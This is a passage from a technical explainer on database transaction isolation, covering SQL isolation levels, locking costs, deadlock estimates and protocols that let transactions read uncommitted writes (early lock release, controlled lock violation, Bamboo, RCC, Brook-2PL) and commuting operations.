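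PostgreSQL's strictest setting detects such cases and aborts one of the transactions. The manual therefore warns programs running at that setting not to rely on data until the transaction that read it has committed, even if that transaction made no changes. An exception is a read-only transaction set to wait for a safe snapshot before it starts.

Oracle's *MySQL 8.4 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 8.4* explains that a transaction that has updated some rows may see the new versions alongside older versions of other rows. If other sessions are updating the same table, the transaction may see the table in a state that never existed in the database.

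A database that keeps several versions of a row must still control writes. In PostgreSQL, a transaction that tries to update a row another transaction has changed waits for that transaction to end. If the first transaction rolls back, the second updates the original row. If the first commits, the outcome depends on the isolation level. At the default level, the second transaction applies its update to the new version of the row, provided the row still matches its search. At stricter levels, PostgreSQL aborts the second transaction with an error, and the program has to run it again from the beginning.

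### The SQL isolation levels

Most programmers choose an isolation level and never choose directly between cascadeless and strict schedules. The 1992 standard for SQL, the usual language for querying databases, defines four levels: Read Uncommitted, Read Committed, Repeatable Read and Serializable. It distinguishes them mainly by which of three undesirable events they allow, one of which is the dirty read.

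Berenson and colleagues found the standard's definition of a dirty read ambiguous. It describes T2 reading T1's uncommitted change and adds that if T1 then rolls back, T2 has read something that never really existed. The narrow interpretation forbids this only when T1 aborts and T2 commits. The broad one forbids T2 from reading the change before T1 ends, whatever happens next. They argued for the broad interpretation because the narrow one would allow a transaction to read a total of $60 during the $40 transfer when both transactions commit.

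Berenson and colleagues also found that the standard did not mention dirty writes, in which one transaction overwrites another's uncommitted value. As a result, only its Serializable level ruled them out. They recommended forbidding dirty writes at every level, because otherwise the system cannot undo changes by restoring previous values. They noted that even the weakest locking systems already held write locks until the end of the transaction for this reason.

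With these corrections, the levels correspond to the classes of schedule as follows:

| SQL level | Dirty writes | Dirty reads | What its schedules guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Uncommitted | not possible | possible | none of the three classes |
| Read Committed | not possible | not possible | strict |
| Repeatable Read | not possible | not possible | strict, and items stay unchanged while a transaction that has read them is running |
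| Serializable | not possible | not possible | strict and serializable |

Read Committed matches the strict class because it forbids both dirty writes and dirty reads, so no transaction may overwrite or read an item until the item's last writer has ended. It does not prevent the lost deposit. PostgreSQL's manual describes another surprising result at this level. A table has two rows, with hit counts of 9 and 10, and one transaction adds 1 to each. Meanwhile, another transaction issues a command to delete every row with a count of 10. The delete skips the row with 9 and waits for the other row, whose count is 11 once the update commits. It therefore deletes nothing, even though the table contained a row with a count of 10 both before and after the update.

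Berenson and colleagues acknowledged that their corrected definitions were restated locking rules. In *A New Basis for an SQL Isolation Level Standard*, Adya, Liskov and O'Neil proposed definitions that would also suit multiversion systems and systems that check for conflicts only at the end of a transaction. *Generalized Isolation Level Definitions* (2016), a summary of this approach, describes a version of Read Committed that lets a transaction read uncommitted data but requires it to abort if the writer aborts. This ensures that no committed transaction has read an aborted value, but aborts can still cascade.

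Read Uncommitted, by contrast, permits aborted reads, as in `w1[x] r2[x] c2 a1`. T1's abort does not cascade, because the system neither delays T2's commit nor aborts T2. The system can still restore x correctly because it prevents dirty writes. But if T2 has written a result based on the aborted value, transactions at stricter isolation levels will read that result as ordinary committed data. Berenson and colleagues leave it to application designers to prevent such errors from spreading.

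Databases differ in whether they let transactions read uncommitted data. PostgreSQL accepts a request for Read Uncommitted but treats it as Read Committed, so a query never sees another transaction's uncommitted rows. The manual lists sequences, the counters that generate identifiers, as an exception to the usual rules. Other transactions see a change to a sequence immediately, but an abort does not reverse it, so a number that another transaction has seen is never rolled back.

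MySQL does allow dirty reads at this level, although its default is Repeatable Read. MySQL's *Transaction Isolation Levels* suggests weaker levels for jobs such as bulk reporting, where exact, repeatable results matter less than avoiding locking overhead. MariaDB's *READ UNCOMMITTED* confirms that this related database also allows dirty reads.

Microsoft's SQL Server offers all the main ways of handling a row that another transaction has changed but not committed. Depending on the settings, a reader waits, gets the earlier committed version, or reads the uncommitted one, according to Microsoft's *Isolation Levels in the Database Engine*. At the default level, Read Committed, the reader normally waits, and *Understanding the Available Transaction Isolation Levels* adds that the wait has no time limit unless someone sets one. At Read Uncommitted, the reader takes no read locks and ignores other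 transactions' write locks, according to *SET TRANSACTION ISOLATION LEVEL (Transact-SQL)*. Programmers can get the same effect for a single table in a query with the NOLOCK option. Whatever the setting, a transaction always takes an exclusive lock on the data it modifies, according to *Describe blocking and locking*.

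## What waiting for commits costs

Under strict two-phase locking, a transaction that locks an item for writing holds the lock until it commits or aborts. The write may take only a moment, but other transactions that need the item must also wait for the first transaction to finish its work on other items, which may take much longer.

Suppose three transactions, T1, T2 and T3, arrive at once. Each takes 10 ms to add a payment to the same total, then works for 90 ms on records that no other transaction uses. In the timeline below, each character stands for 10 ms. `U` is the update of the total, `=` is other work, `.` is waiting and `c` is the commit.

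```
T1  U=========c
T2  ..........U=========c
T3  ....................U=========c
```

T3 finishes after 300 ms and spends 200 of them waiting, although the three updates take only 30 ms between them. If each transaction kept the total to itself only while updating it, the timeline would look like this:

```
T1  U=========c
T2  .U=========c
T3  ..U=========c
```

Now T3 finishes after 120 ms. *Releasing Locks As Early As You Can* treats this second pattern as the ideal for a record that many transactions need. But the pattern isn't strict, because T2 and T3 build on an uncommitted total, and an abort of T1 would cascade to both.

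If each transaction holds the write lock on an item for t seconds, at most 1/t transactions per second can update that item (Bernstein and Newcomer 2001, *Locking*). In the first timeline t is 0.1 seconds, so the limit is ten per second, however many processors the machine has. Database engineers call items in such demand hot spots. Typical examples are the total held at a bank branch, which every deposit and withdrawal changes, and the counter that supplies the next order number. Locking smaller pieces of data doesn't help, because a total is already a single field.

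A program can sometimes shorten the wait and keep strictness by updating the popular item last. If the three transactions did their 90 ms of other work first, each would hold the total for only 10 ms, and T3 would again finish after 120 ms. This works only if the rest of the transaction doesn't need the item's value. A program that labels its records with an order number, for example, needs the number before it can write them. Yoo, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Deadlock Handling with Redo Log-Based Speculative Versioning under High Contention*, found that the updates that cause conflicts typically come early in a transaction. They attribute this to application logic, the need for unique identifiers and the habit of taking locks in an order that avoids deadlocks.

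For some operations, the system can avoid holding a lock for the whole transaction by running the operation twice. Take "reserve a seat if any are left", which returns only yes or no. The system first records the answer, discards the change and releases the lock. When the transaction is ready to commit, the system locks the seat count, repeats the operation and aborts the transaction if the answer has changed. Two transactions can both get a yes and both commit if two seats are left, but if only one is left, the slower transaction aborts.

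### The chance of having to wait

Transactions can also conflict when no item is especially popular. *The Dangers of Replication and a Solution* (Gray, Helland and colleagues, 1996) estimates how often this happens, assuming that N transactions are active at a time, that each locks k of the database's D items one after another, and that every item is equally likely to be chosen.

An active transaction is on average halfway through, so it holds about k/2 locks, and all of them together hold about Nk/2. A request for a lock therefore finds the item taken with probability Nk/2D. Each transaction makes k requests, so the chance that it has to wait at least once is

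`1 − (1 − Nk/2D)^k`

which is close to Nk²/2D as long as the result is small.

In a deadlock between two transactions, each waits for the other. The chance that a given transaction waits for another is about Nk²/2D. The chance that the other transaction is also waiting for the first is N times smaller, or about k²/2D. The chance that a given transaction deadlocks this way is the product of the two, about Nk⁴/4D².

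N equals the number of transactions that start per second times how long each one lasts, which is the number of steps times the time per step. The table gives N for a database of 10,000 items, in which ten transactions start every second and each locks ten items.

| | Steps of 10 ms | Steps of 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of a transaction | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Active transactions (N) | 1 | 100 |
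| Chance that one request finds the item locked | 0.05% | 5% |
| Chance that a transaction has to wait | 0.5% | 40% |
| Chance that a transaction deadlocks | 0.0025% | 0.25% |
| Time between deadlocks | 67 minutes | 40 seconds |

Both columns describe the same transactions, starting at the same rate and locking the same number of items. They differ only in the time per step, which makes a wait 80 times as likely in the second column. The waits also last longer. According to Thomasian (2024), in *Heterogeneous Data Access Model for Concurrency Control*, a transaction blocked by one that is still running waits for about a third of a transaction's duration, which is 33 ms in the first column and more than three seconds in the second. On these figures, the average delay per transaction rises from about 0.17 ms to about 1.7 seconds. Transactions that last a hundred times as long lose ten thousand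 times as much time to waiting, so strictness barely slows short transactions but substantially slows long ones.

Larger transactions raise the risk of deadlock faster than the risk of waiting. If each transaction locks twenty items instead of ten, and each step still takes 10 ms, waits become eight times as likely and deadlocks 32 times as likely. Gray and colleagues calculated that making transactions ten times larger multiplies the number of deadlocks per second by 100,000. Thomasian argues that the deadlock formula gives results about three times too high, because a request causes a deadlock only if the other transaction is already waiting. His correction doesn't change the growth rates.

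The estimate is too optimistic in two other ways. First, it assumes that all items are equally popular. Thomasian corrects for this by dividing D by b²/c + (1 − b)²/(1 − c), where a share b of the requests goes to a share c of the items. If half the requests go to 1% of the items, the 10,000 items cause as many conflicts as about 400 evenly used ones. With steps of 10 ms, this raises the chance of having to wait from 0.5% to about 12%.

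The formula also ignores the effect of waiting on the number of active transactions. A transaction that waits lasts longer and keeps the locks it already has, so others are more likely to have to wait for it. Beyond a certain load, each new transaction takes a few locks, gets stuck and blocks others, and the system completes fewer transactions. Bernstein and Newcomer call this lock thrashing and report that it begins when about 30% of active transactions are blocked. In Thomasian's equations, which also count waits behind transactions that are themselves waiting, throughput peaks at the same point. For the example with one-second steps, these equations give a peak of about nine completed transactions a second. Ten start every second, so the backlog would keep growing, and the 40% in the table is too low.

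When a system aborts transactions to break deadlocks, retrying them adds to the load. *Brook-2PL* (Habibi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which retries cause new conflicts, which lead to more retries and can end in a complete outage.

### Transactions that last for days

Gray had already identified duration as a weakness of the transaction concept in 1981. The largest airlines and banks then had about 10,000 terminals but only about 100 active transactions at any moment, because each transaction lasted a second or two. About one transaction in a thousand had to wait, and deadlocks were so rare that he compared them to miracles.

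Gray contrasted this with a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotel rooms for one customer. To the customer, the whole trip is a single transaction, which may stay open for days or weeks and can still be cancelled. Gray expected similar cases in insurance, government and electronic mail. The description also fits an AI agent that changes a code base for hours before anyone approves the result. Thousands of such transactions would be active at once, and locking would handle them badly because of the 1/t limit. If each booking locked the same record for a week, only 52 customers a year could use it.

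Gray proposed that a transaction should hold locks only while making changes and release them while it is "sleeping", for example while a customer thinks about an itinerary. Other transactions would then see its uncommitted updates. If it later aborted, the system would have to undo its changes without erasing later changes that others had made to the same items. He knew how to do this for additions and subtractions, but wrote that "No one knows how far this trick can be generalized."

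A crash also loses more work when transactions are long. Systems of the time aborted all active transactions when they restarted. Gray thought this tolerable when 100 people at terminals had to resubmit a few seconds of work, but not when 10,000 transactions had been open for days. He suggested save points, where a transaction records its state so that it can resume from there after a crash.

A common solution for programs that wait for people is to split the work into two short transactions and hold no locks in between. Bernstein and Newcomer describe a contractor who needs 20 windows within two weeks. The first transaction reads the supplier's catalogue, and the contractor then talks to his customer for as long as they like. The second transaction checks that the promised delivery date is still the same before placing the order. If the date has changed, the contractor has to choose again.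 The check protects the order against a stale read, but the program needs a way to identify which values on the screen mattered to the decision. The work in between also has to be easy to repeat, because a change at the supplier can invalidate all of it.

### How much time real workloads lose

Yoo and colleagues measured how much of their total running time MySQL transactions spent waiting for another writer to release a write lock. They ran six benchmarks, each for 30 minutes with 128 clients.

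| Benchmark | What it imitates | Share of time spent waiting for write locks |
|---|---|---|
| TPC-C | order processing for warehouses | 93.9% |
| Wikipedia | an online encyclopedia | 51.9% |
| YCSB-A | reads and updates, mostly of popular records | 50.6% |
| Epinions | a consumer review site | 0.04% |
| AuctionMark | an auction site | about 0% |
| TATP | a phone network's subscriber records | about 0% |

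The performance loss from strictness therefore depends on whether transactions compete for the same records. In the three benchmarks at the bottom of the table they hardly ever do, and strictness has almost no effect on performance.

The TPC-C figure comes from a deliberately crowded set-up. Yoo and colleagues ran every benchmark at its smallest size, so all 128 clients shared a single TPC-C warehouse. TPC-C normally adds warehouses as the load grows, and Thomasian notes that it causes little competition for locks. The 93.9% measures the loss at a hot spot, and a typical order-processing system would lose much less.

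Payment transactions in TPC-C follow the pattern of the three-transaction timeline. Each one updates the warehouse's record early and holds the lock until it commits. As the number of clients grew to 128, the average time for a Payment rose from 0.7 ms to 190 ms, while the time spent on actual work hardly changed. Throughput stopped rising at about eight clients. With 128 clients, the machine used less than 1.7% of its processing capacity, or about two of its 128 cores.

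Some of the waiting was unnecessary even for a strict schedule. Payment and New-Order, the transaction that enters an order, both update the record of a sales district, but they change different fields. MySQL locks the whole record, so they wait for each other. Locking individual fields would remove these waits, but not the queue for the warehouse total.

### Why old versions help readers but not writers

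In a multiversion database such as MySQL, ordinary reads don't have to wait for writers. This matters most for long reports, which read a lot of data. Under two-phase locking, a report would hold read locks on all of that data and block every update to it until the report finished. In a multiversion database, the report reads old versions and takes no locks. However, its data becomes increasingly out of date while it runs, and the system has to keep every old version the report might still need.

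A writer cannot use an old value in the same way. If two transactions both added a payment to the last committed total, the later write would erase the earlier one, as happened with the two deposits into one account. The second writer needs the first one's result, which may not be committed yet. The system can make the second writer wait, as MySQL does, or let it continue and abort it when it tries to commit, as under the "first committer wins" rule of snapshot isolation.

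Aborting a transaction avoids the wait but wastes the work already done, which is a bad trade for a long transaction. Gray made this point about early designs that kept old versions of data, in which a conflict usually aborted the writing transaction. A long job with many updates might never finish, because any update could force it to start again.

The remaining option is to let the second writer read the first one's uncommitted total and continue. The risk is that the first transaction then aborts, but no more than 4.5% of transactions aborted in any of the six benchmarks, so most writers that waited were waiting for a transaction that later committed.

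## Letting transactions read uncommitted writes

If T2 adds a payment to a total that T1 has changed but not committed, the system has to remember that T2 relied on T1. It does so with a commit dependency, a rule that T2 may commit only after T1 has committed and must abort if T1 aborts. What happens next depends on T1:

`r1[x] w1[x] r2[x] w2[x] (T2 waits) c1 c2`

`r1[x] w1[x] r2[x] w2[x] a1 a2`

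Both schedules are recoverable, because the system never lets T2 commit before T1. Neither is cascadeless, because `r2[x]` comes before T1 has ended.

### Recording and resolving commit dependencies

*High-Performance Concurrency Control Mechanisms for Main-Memory Databases* describes a design in which each transaction has a counter and a list of the transactions that depend on it. When T2 reads from T1, the system puts T2 on T1's list and adds one to T2's counter. When T1 commits, the system subtracts one from the counter of every transaction on that list. T2 can commit once its counter is zero.

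T2 therefore waits at most once, just before it commits, no matter how many uncommitted values it has read. Often it does not wait at all, because the transactions that wrote them have committed by the time it finishes.

Two transactions that read from each other can never commit, just like the ring of three described earlier:

`w1[x] w2[y] r2[x] r1[y]`

Each transaction's counter is at one and can reach zero only after the other transaction commits. Aborting one transaction would free the other in an ordinary deadlock over locks, but it does not here. The loop is also harder to detect because neither transaction is waiting for a lock.

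The problem can arise with a single item. If T1 writes x, T2 reads and overwrites it, and T1 then updates x again, each transaction depends on the other's uncommitted write. A system that exposes uncommitted writes should therefore, if it can, wait until the writer has finished with an item before exposing it. Some designs wait much longer, which gives up some of the speed but leaves fewer ways for the writer to fail after that.

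### Exposing writes once the writer has begun to commit

A transaction's work is finished when its program requests a commit, but the commit takes time. Databases keep a log on storage that survives a crash, and a transaction has committed only when its commit record has reached that storage. *Controlled Lock Violation* (Graefe, Lillibridge and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a simple transaction runs in 0.01 ms, while writing the commit record takes about 0.1 ms on flash storage and 10 ms on traditional disks. With disks, a transaction that holds its locks until the end can hold them for a thousand times as long as its work takes.

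Early lock release avoids most of this delay. The system puts the commit record in a memory buffer, releases the transaction's locks, and then waits for the buffer to reach storage. Meanwhile, other transactions can use the new values. The first transaction has already passed all its checks and needs no more locks, so it can no longer cancel itself or get into a deadlock. In a database with a single log, almost nothing but a crash can stop it from committing.

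A single log also keeps the commits in the right order, because the system writes the buffer to storage in sequence and T2's commit record cannot get there before T1's. In *Improving OLTP concurrency through Early Lock Release*, Athanassoulis, Johnson and colleagues added the technique to Shore-MT, a research database engine. Throughput rose by up to 2 times on the order-processing benchmark TPC-C and up to 7 times on TPC-B, which imitates bank deposits and withdrawals. On TPC-C with 100 warehouses, the technique made no significant difference below about two threads per warehouse, because there was not enough other work to do while a commit record was being written to storage.

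Early versions had a flaw, however. A read-only transaction writes no commit record, so the order of the log does not make it wait for T1. It could read T1's new value, report it to a user and finish before T1's commit record reached storage. If the system then crashed, the user would have an answer based on a value that the restart had erased. Graefe and colleagues give an example in which the error spreads to a second database. T1 changes a record from 10 to 11 in a database with slow storage, and T2 copies the 11 into a database with fast storage. T2 commits, then the first database crashes and its record goes back to 10, while the copy remains 11.

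One repair is to tag each released item with the log position of the writer's commit record. Controlled lock violation, the alternative proposed by Graefe and colleagues, keeps the locks but lets other transactions ignore them once the holder's commit record is in the log buffer. A transaction that ignores a write lock notes the position of that commit record and cannot commit until the log on storage reaches it. A transaction with several dependencies needs to keep only the latest position, because a log that reaches it also contains all the earlier records. Keeping the locks also preserves their types. Ignoring a read lock, for example, creates no dependency.

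In tests on TPC-B with simulated storage delays, controlled lock violation raised throughput by a factor of up to 5 when a commit took 1 ms and up to 2 when it took 10 ms. Early lock release performed about equally well.

If transactions take 0.01 ms and commits take 10 ms, a chain of 1,000 transactions could build up, each depending on the one before. Graefe and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like severe "abort amplification", but argue that it does little harm because a crash would have aborted any unfinished transactions anyway, and under ordinary locking the later ones would not have got past the first lock.

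The argument is weaker for a transaction that covers several databases. Such a transaction usually commits in two phases. Each database first confirms that it can commit, and a coordinator then tells them all to go ahead. With disks, letting other transactions past the locks at the start of the first phase would cut the time they are blocked from about 20 ms to 0.01 ms. But one database may still refuse to commit, so the transaction can fail without a crash. Graefe and colleagues, who had not yet built this version, advise waiting for the second phase if such failures are frequent.

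### Exposing writes after the last update

They also considered exposing writes before the program requests a commit. In their example, a stored procedure (a program kept inside the database) takes money from one account, adds it to another and then records the transfer. The last step doesn't touch the accounts, so other transactions could use the new balances while it runs.

Bamboo, the protocol introduced in *Releasing Locks As Early As You Can*, applies this idea to transactions in general. For every item, it keeps a list of transactions waiting for the lock, a list of those that own it and a "retired" list of those that have finished updating the item but have not yet committed. Suppose T1 and T2 both want to update x:

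1. T1 gets the write lock on x and becomes its owner, while T2 waits.
2. After T1's last update of x, the system moves T1 to the retired list. T2 becomes the owner and reads T1's value.
3. Because T1 is on the retired list, the system adds one to T2's commit counter.
4. When T1 commits, it leaves the list, and the system subtracts one from T2's counter. T2 can commit when its counter is zero.
5. If T1 aborts instead, the system aborts every transaction that comes after T1 on the retired list of x, together with the current owner. It does the same for every other item that T1 wrote, and then for the items that the newly aborted transactions wrote.

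A transaction that has only read an item can abort without affecting those after it.

Bamboo finds a transaction's last update to a record by using notes from the programmer or by analyzing the program. The analysis looks for later operations that might update the same record and, where possible, works out early which record they will use. If a client sends its operations one at a time, Bamboo has no later operations to analyze, so it exposes each write immediately. If the transaction then writes the same record again, Bamboo aborts every transaction that used the first value.

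Bamboo prevents loops by giving priority to older transactions. When a transaction requests an item, the system aborts any younger transaction that owns the item or is on the item's retired list, if their operations conflict. Transactions can then depend only on older ones, so no loop can form. This rule is called wound-wait, and ordinary locking systems use it too.

#### When cascades cost more than they save

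At high contention, one abort in Bamboo can cause as many transactions to abort as are running at the time. The harm is limited because most of those transactions would have been waiting for a lock under strict locking, and largely could not have started the work they lose. An aborted transaction has also loaded the data it needs into the processor's cache, which makes the second attempt faster.

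*Releasing Locks As Early As You Can* compares the two costs with the same approximations that Gray and colleagues used for waits and deadlocks. N transactions are active, and each locks k items. Under ordinary locking, a transaction that meets a conflict waits for about half the duration of a transaction. In Bamboo, it waits only for one step out of k + 1. A cascade can reach it only if another active transaction aborts, and the chance that one of them does so because of a deadlock is at most N times the chance of a single deadlock. If each cascade wastes at most one whole execution, Bamboo comes out ahead whenever

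`N × P(deadlock) < 1/2 − 1/(k + 1)`

In the earlier example of a database with 10,000 items in which each transaction locks ten, the right-hand side is 0.41. With 100 active transactions, the chance that a given one deadlocks is 0.25%, so the left-hand side is 0.25 and Bamboo gains. The left-hand side grows with the square of N and passes 0.41 at about 128 active transactions. Above that number, Bamboo may still gain because the formula uses a worst-case estimate of its overhead, but the gain is no longer guaranteed.

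The formula counts only cascades that start with a deadlock. It leaves out those that start when a program or user cancels a transaction. Such cancellations happen under any kind of locking, but they affect other transactions only if those have read the cancelled transaction's writes.

In the experiments, Bamboo's advantage over wound-wait locking depended heavily on the workload. Its largest gain, 19 times the throughput of wound-wait, came from long transactions that all updated one popular record at the start. With only one such record, no deadlock is possible and nothing cascades, so this is close to the best case. Tests with two popular records produced cascades. When ten operations separated the two, Bamboo was 37% faster than wound-wait even though its abort rate was 72% higher.

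On TPC-C with a single warehouse, Bamboo raised throughput by up to 2 times when the whole program ran inside the database and by up to 4 times when a client sent each operation over a network. Network delays make transactions longer, so locks held to the end block others for longer. In another benchmark with little competition for records, Bamboo was about 10% slower than ordinary locking because of its extra bookkeeping. To limit this overhead, it does not expose writes made in the last 15% of a transaction's operations, because their locks would soon be released anyway.

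### Keeping uncommitted versions out of the data pages

RCC, a protocol that Yoo and colleagues proposed in 2026, exposes each write as soon as the transaction makes it. It differs from Bamboo mainly in where it stores the new value.

Bamboo writes uncommitted values directly into the database's own copy of the record. If T1, T2 and T3 have each added a payment to the same total and T1 aborts, the system has to undo all three changes, and any new transaction that needs the total must wait until the undoing is finished. RCC leaves the last committed total in place. T1 makes a new version in its own area of memory, T2 makes another from T1's version, and T3 makes a third from T2's. The system copies a version into the database only when its transaction commits. If T1 aborts, the system discards all three versions at once. Because there is no saved value to restore, RCC also removes the usual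 reason for forbidding one transaction to overwrite another's uncommitted value.

Yoo and colleagues also criticise wound-wait, the method Bamboo uses to prevent loops. It aborts younger transactions even when no loop would have formed, and the system has to compare transactions' ages every time one of them requests a contested record. In one benchmark, committed transactions spent 2.9% of their time on these checks, or waiting behind them, with 16 threads and 41.4% with 128. RCC lets loops form and looks for them in the background. If a loop contains a read-only transaction, RCC gives priority to aborting that one, because no other transaction depends on it.

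On TPC-C with one warehouse and 128 threads, RCC achieved 2.9 times the throughput of Bamboo and 3.3 times that of Rebirth-Retire, a later variant that avoids Bamboo's unnecessary aborts. A second version of RCC tracks individual fields, so two transactions that update different fields of the same record do not depend on each other. This version was 1.6 times as fast as the first and 8.6 times as fast as unmodified MySQL.

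RCC's advantage is that its aborts take little work, though it can abort more often than Bamboo and Rebirth-Retire. In a stress test where 64 threads competed for just 100 records, RCC aborted 92% of the time, compared with 84% for Bamboo and 72% for Rebirth-Retire, yet it completed the most transactions. When there is little competition, the overhead of tracking every access reduces RCC's benefit, and in one benchmark it did not consistently beat the other two with up to 32 threads.

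Even when nothing aborts, transactions that use the same record must commit in the sequence in which they locked it, so a short payment transaction that follows a long order transaction has to wait for it to commit. Yoo and colleagues found that this was the main delay left in RCC when many transactions competed for the same records.

### Preventing aborts in advance

Brook-2PL, the protocol of Habibi and colleagues, tries to prevent a transaction from aborting after others have read its writes. It analyses the transactions' programs before they run. If one program locks table A and then table B, while another locks B and then A, the two can deadlock. Brook-2PL moves one of the locks earlier so that both programs lock the tables in the same order. After removing every possible deadlock, it looks for the earliest point at which each program can release a lock without making the schedule unserializable.

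Transactions prepared this way never abort because of a conflict, so the system doesn't need commit dependencies or cascading aborts for them. On TPC-C, Brook-2PL was on average 2.86 times as fast as the methods it was compared with, and it cut 95th-percentile latency by 48%. On a second workload, an online shop for game items, it spent 70% of its time on useful work, compared with 41% for the others.

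These gains depend on knowing the programs in advance. Brook-2PL can also run transactions that it has not analysed, but these may have to abort, and its advantage over wound-wait disappeared when they made up more than half of the total. People and programs can cancel a transaction only before it releases its first lock. After that, they have to offset its effects with a compensating transaction. Where such cancellations are needed but rare, Habibi and colleagues mention the alternative of tracking dirty reads and cascading aborts, as Bamboo does.

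The speed-ups in these papers are hard to compare because each team built its own versions of the competing protocols. Bamboo's designers reported up to twice the throughput of wound-wait on TPC-C for programs that run inside the database. Habibi and colleagues found hardly any difference between Bamboo and wound-wait under heavy competition. Measurements by Yoo and colleagues imply that Bamboo was about 1.8 times as fast as MySQL's own locking. The tests all show that exposing writes early can help when many transactions need the same records, but they don't reliably show how much.

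### When early exposure pays

Suppose ten transactions form a chain in which each has read from the one before, and each fails for reasons of its own with probability p. The last can commit only if none of the ten fails. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is

`(1 − p)^10`

Two values for p come from the six benchmarks that Yoo and colleagues ran on MySQL, where 1.6% of transactions aborted in TPC-C and 4.5% in AuctionMark. These figures include no cascading aborts, because MySQL does not let writers build on uncommitted values. The last transaction in the chain commits 85% of the time when p is 1.6%, 63% when p is 4.5%, and only 3% when p is 30%. A 30% failure rate would be extraordinary for a database, but not for work that a person still has to approve, such as an AI agent's changes to a code base.

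A low chance of success for the last transaction does not mean that waiting would have been faster. Take the earlier example in which each transaction spends 10 ms updating a shared total and then 90 ms on other work, and suppose that there is always another transaction ready to start. Assume also that failures appear only at the end of a transaction and that there are enough processors for everyone. Under strict locking, one transaction ends every 100 ms. With early exposure, one ends every 10 ms as long as nothing fails. After a failure, the system has to abort the nine transactions behind it and start again, so the next one ends 100 ms later. The average gap is therefore

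`100p + 10(1 − p)` ms

and dividing 100 ms by this gap gives the gain in speed.

Each failure under strict locking also wastes the 100 ms the failed transaction took. With early exposure, the nine transactions behind it have done 90, 80, 70, and so on down to 10 ms of work, which adds 450 ms to the waste. The table divides this waste among the transactions that commit.

| Chance that a transaction fails by itself | Last of ten commits | Speed compared with strict locking | Wasted work per commit, strict locking | Wasted work per commit, early exposure |
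|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 85% | 8.7 times | 2 ms | 9 ms |
| 4.5% | 63% | 7.1 times | 5 ms | 26 ms |
| 30% | 3% | 2.7 times | 43 ms | 236 ms |

On these assumptions, early exposure is still faster at 30%, but the system then discards more than twice as much work as it keeps. The waste hardly matters if the processors would otherwise be idle, as they mostly were in the crowded TPC-C test on MySQL. If they are already busy, or if each attempt costs money, the wasted work may outweigh the time saved.

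Chains this long form only where many transactions compete for the same item. AuctionMark had the highest abort rate, but its transactions spent almost no time waiting for write locks, so exposing their writes would gain little and create few chains for an abort to spread along. The assumption that transactions fail independently can also be wrong. If a single cause, such as a faulty input, makes several transactions in a chain fail together, the failures are concentrated in fewer chains, so the last transaction has a better chance of committing than the formula gives.

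Only failures that happen after others have read a transaction's writes count toward p. Controlled lock violation can tolerate a chain of 1,000 transactions because it waits until the writer has begun to commit before letting others read its writes, which excludes almost every cause of failure except a crash. If each transaction in the chain still had a 1.6% chance of failing, the last would commit about once in ten million attempts. A program can get part of the same benefit by making its riskiest checks, such as whether the customer has enough money, before it updates a heavily used record.

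The table also assumes that every transaction updates the shared total first, so that a cascade destroys only work that strict locking would have delayed. A transaction that has already done a lot of other work has more to lose. Suppose T2 has worked for B hours when it needs a value that T1 will not commit for another W hours, and that T2 has at least W hours of work left. If it reads the value now and T1 commits, T2 saves W hours. If T1 aborts at the end of that time, T2 has to repeat the B hours it did before the read. The W hours since then are no loss, because T2 would have spent them waiting. On average, reading now saves time if

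`(1 − p)W > pB`

T2 can therefore risk up to 61 hours of earlier work to save one hour of waiting if p is 1.6%, 21 hours if p is 4.5%, and 2.3 hours if p is 30%. If T1 has itself read from other unfinished transactions, p has to include the chance that any of them fails. With nine transactions ahead of T2, each with a 4.5% chance of failing, p is 34%.

If the system can return T2 to a save point taken just before the read, T2 keeps its B hours of earlier work and repeats only what came after the read.

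## Undoing a change without aborting its readers

When T2 has read T1's uncommitted write and T1 aborts, every design described so far also aborts T2. A system that tracks only reads and writes has to do this, because T2 may have used what it read. A system with information about what the operations do can sometimes establish that T2 would have done the same without T1, and let T2 continue. Even if T2 would have acted differently, people can keep its results and offset T1's changes with a new action, called compensation.

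### Operations that commute

Suppose a counter x stands at 10. T1 adds 5, T2 adds 3, and then T1 aborts:

`inc1[x,5] inc2[x,3] a1`

T1 adds 5 to the counter x, taking it from 10 to 15, and T2 then adds 3, taking it to 18. If the system undoes T1 by restoring the value saved before T1's addition, x returns to 10 and T2's addition is lost too. If it subtracts 5 instead, x becomes 13, which is what T2 would have produced alone. With subtraction, T2 can commit before or after T1 ends, and T1's abort doesn't affect it.

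Subtraction works here because additions commute, meaning they give the same result in either order. The system can therefore treat T1's addition as if it had come last, just before the subtraction that cancels it. Subtraction also relies on additions returning no value to the program. T2 doesn't receive the counter's value, whether 10 or 15, so nothing else it does can depend on T1.

*Serializability Theory* covers both points by extending the definition of a conflict. Two operations conflict if their order can affect the final value of an item or a value that either of them returns. Increments and decrements then don't conflict with each other, but they do conflict with reads and writes. A transaction that reads the total is therefore caught again:

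`inc1[x,5] inc2[x,3] r3[x] w3[y] a1`

T3 reads a total of 18, but T1's abort changes the total to 13, so T3 has to abort, along with any transaction that has read the value T3 wrote to y. Commuting operations help when many transactions change a counter and few read it, but not when every transaction checks the total.

Many useful operations don't commute. If T2 doubles the counter instead of adding 3, x goes from 10 to 15 to 30. Subtracting 5 leaves 25, but T2 alone would have produced 20.

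The program also has to tell the system that it is adding. If it reads x, adds 3 itself and writes the result, the scheduler detects only a read and a write, and T2 has to abort. The log also has to record the addition, because an entry with only the old value of x doesn't show how much to subtract.

### Operations that need not commute

In 1987, B. R. Badrinath and Krithi Ramamritham proposed a weaker condition that still prevents cascades. An operation meets this condition relative to an earlier one if it returns the same value whether or not the earlier one took place.

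Suppose T1 adds Ann to an empty waiting list, T2 then adds Ben, and each receives only a confirmation. The two operations don't commute, because the order of the names matters, but T2 would have received the same confirmation without Ann on the list. If T1 aborts, the system removes Ann, which leaves the list that T2 would have made alone. If the operation also returned the customer's place in the queue, T2 would have received 2, but without Ann it would have received 1. T2 would then have had to wait for T1 to finish or risk having to abort.

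The condition can hold for two operations in one order but not the other. Adding a name to a list after another transaction has read it meets the condition, because the addition returns the same confirmation whether or not the read happened. Reading the list after an uncommitted addition does not. A blind write meets the condition relative to an earlier write because it returns no data. This is why T4, which overwrote x without reading it, could continue in the earlier five-transaction example.

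Badrinath and Ramamritham called their condition "recoverability", which is confusing because the textbook uses that word for a property of whole schedules. Their condition is a relation between two operations.

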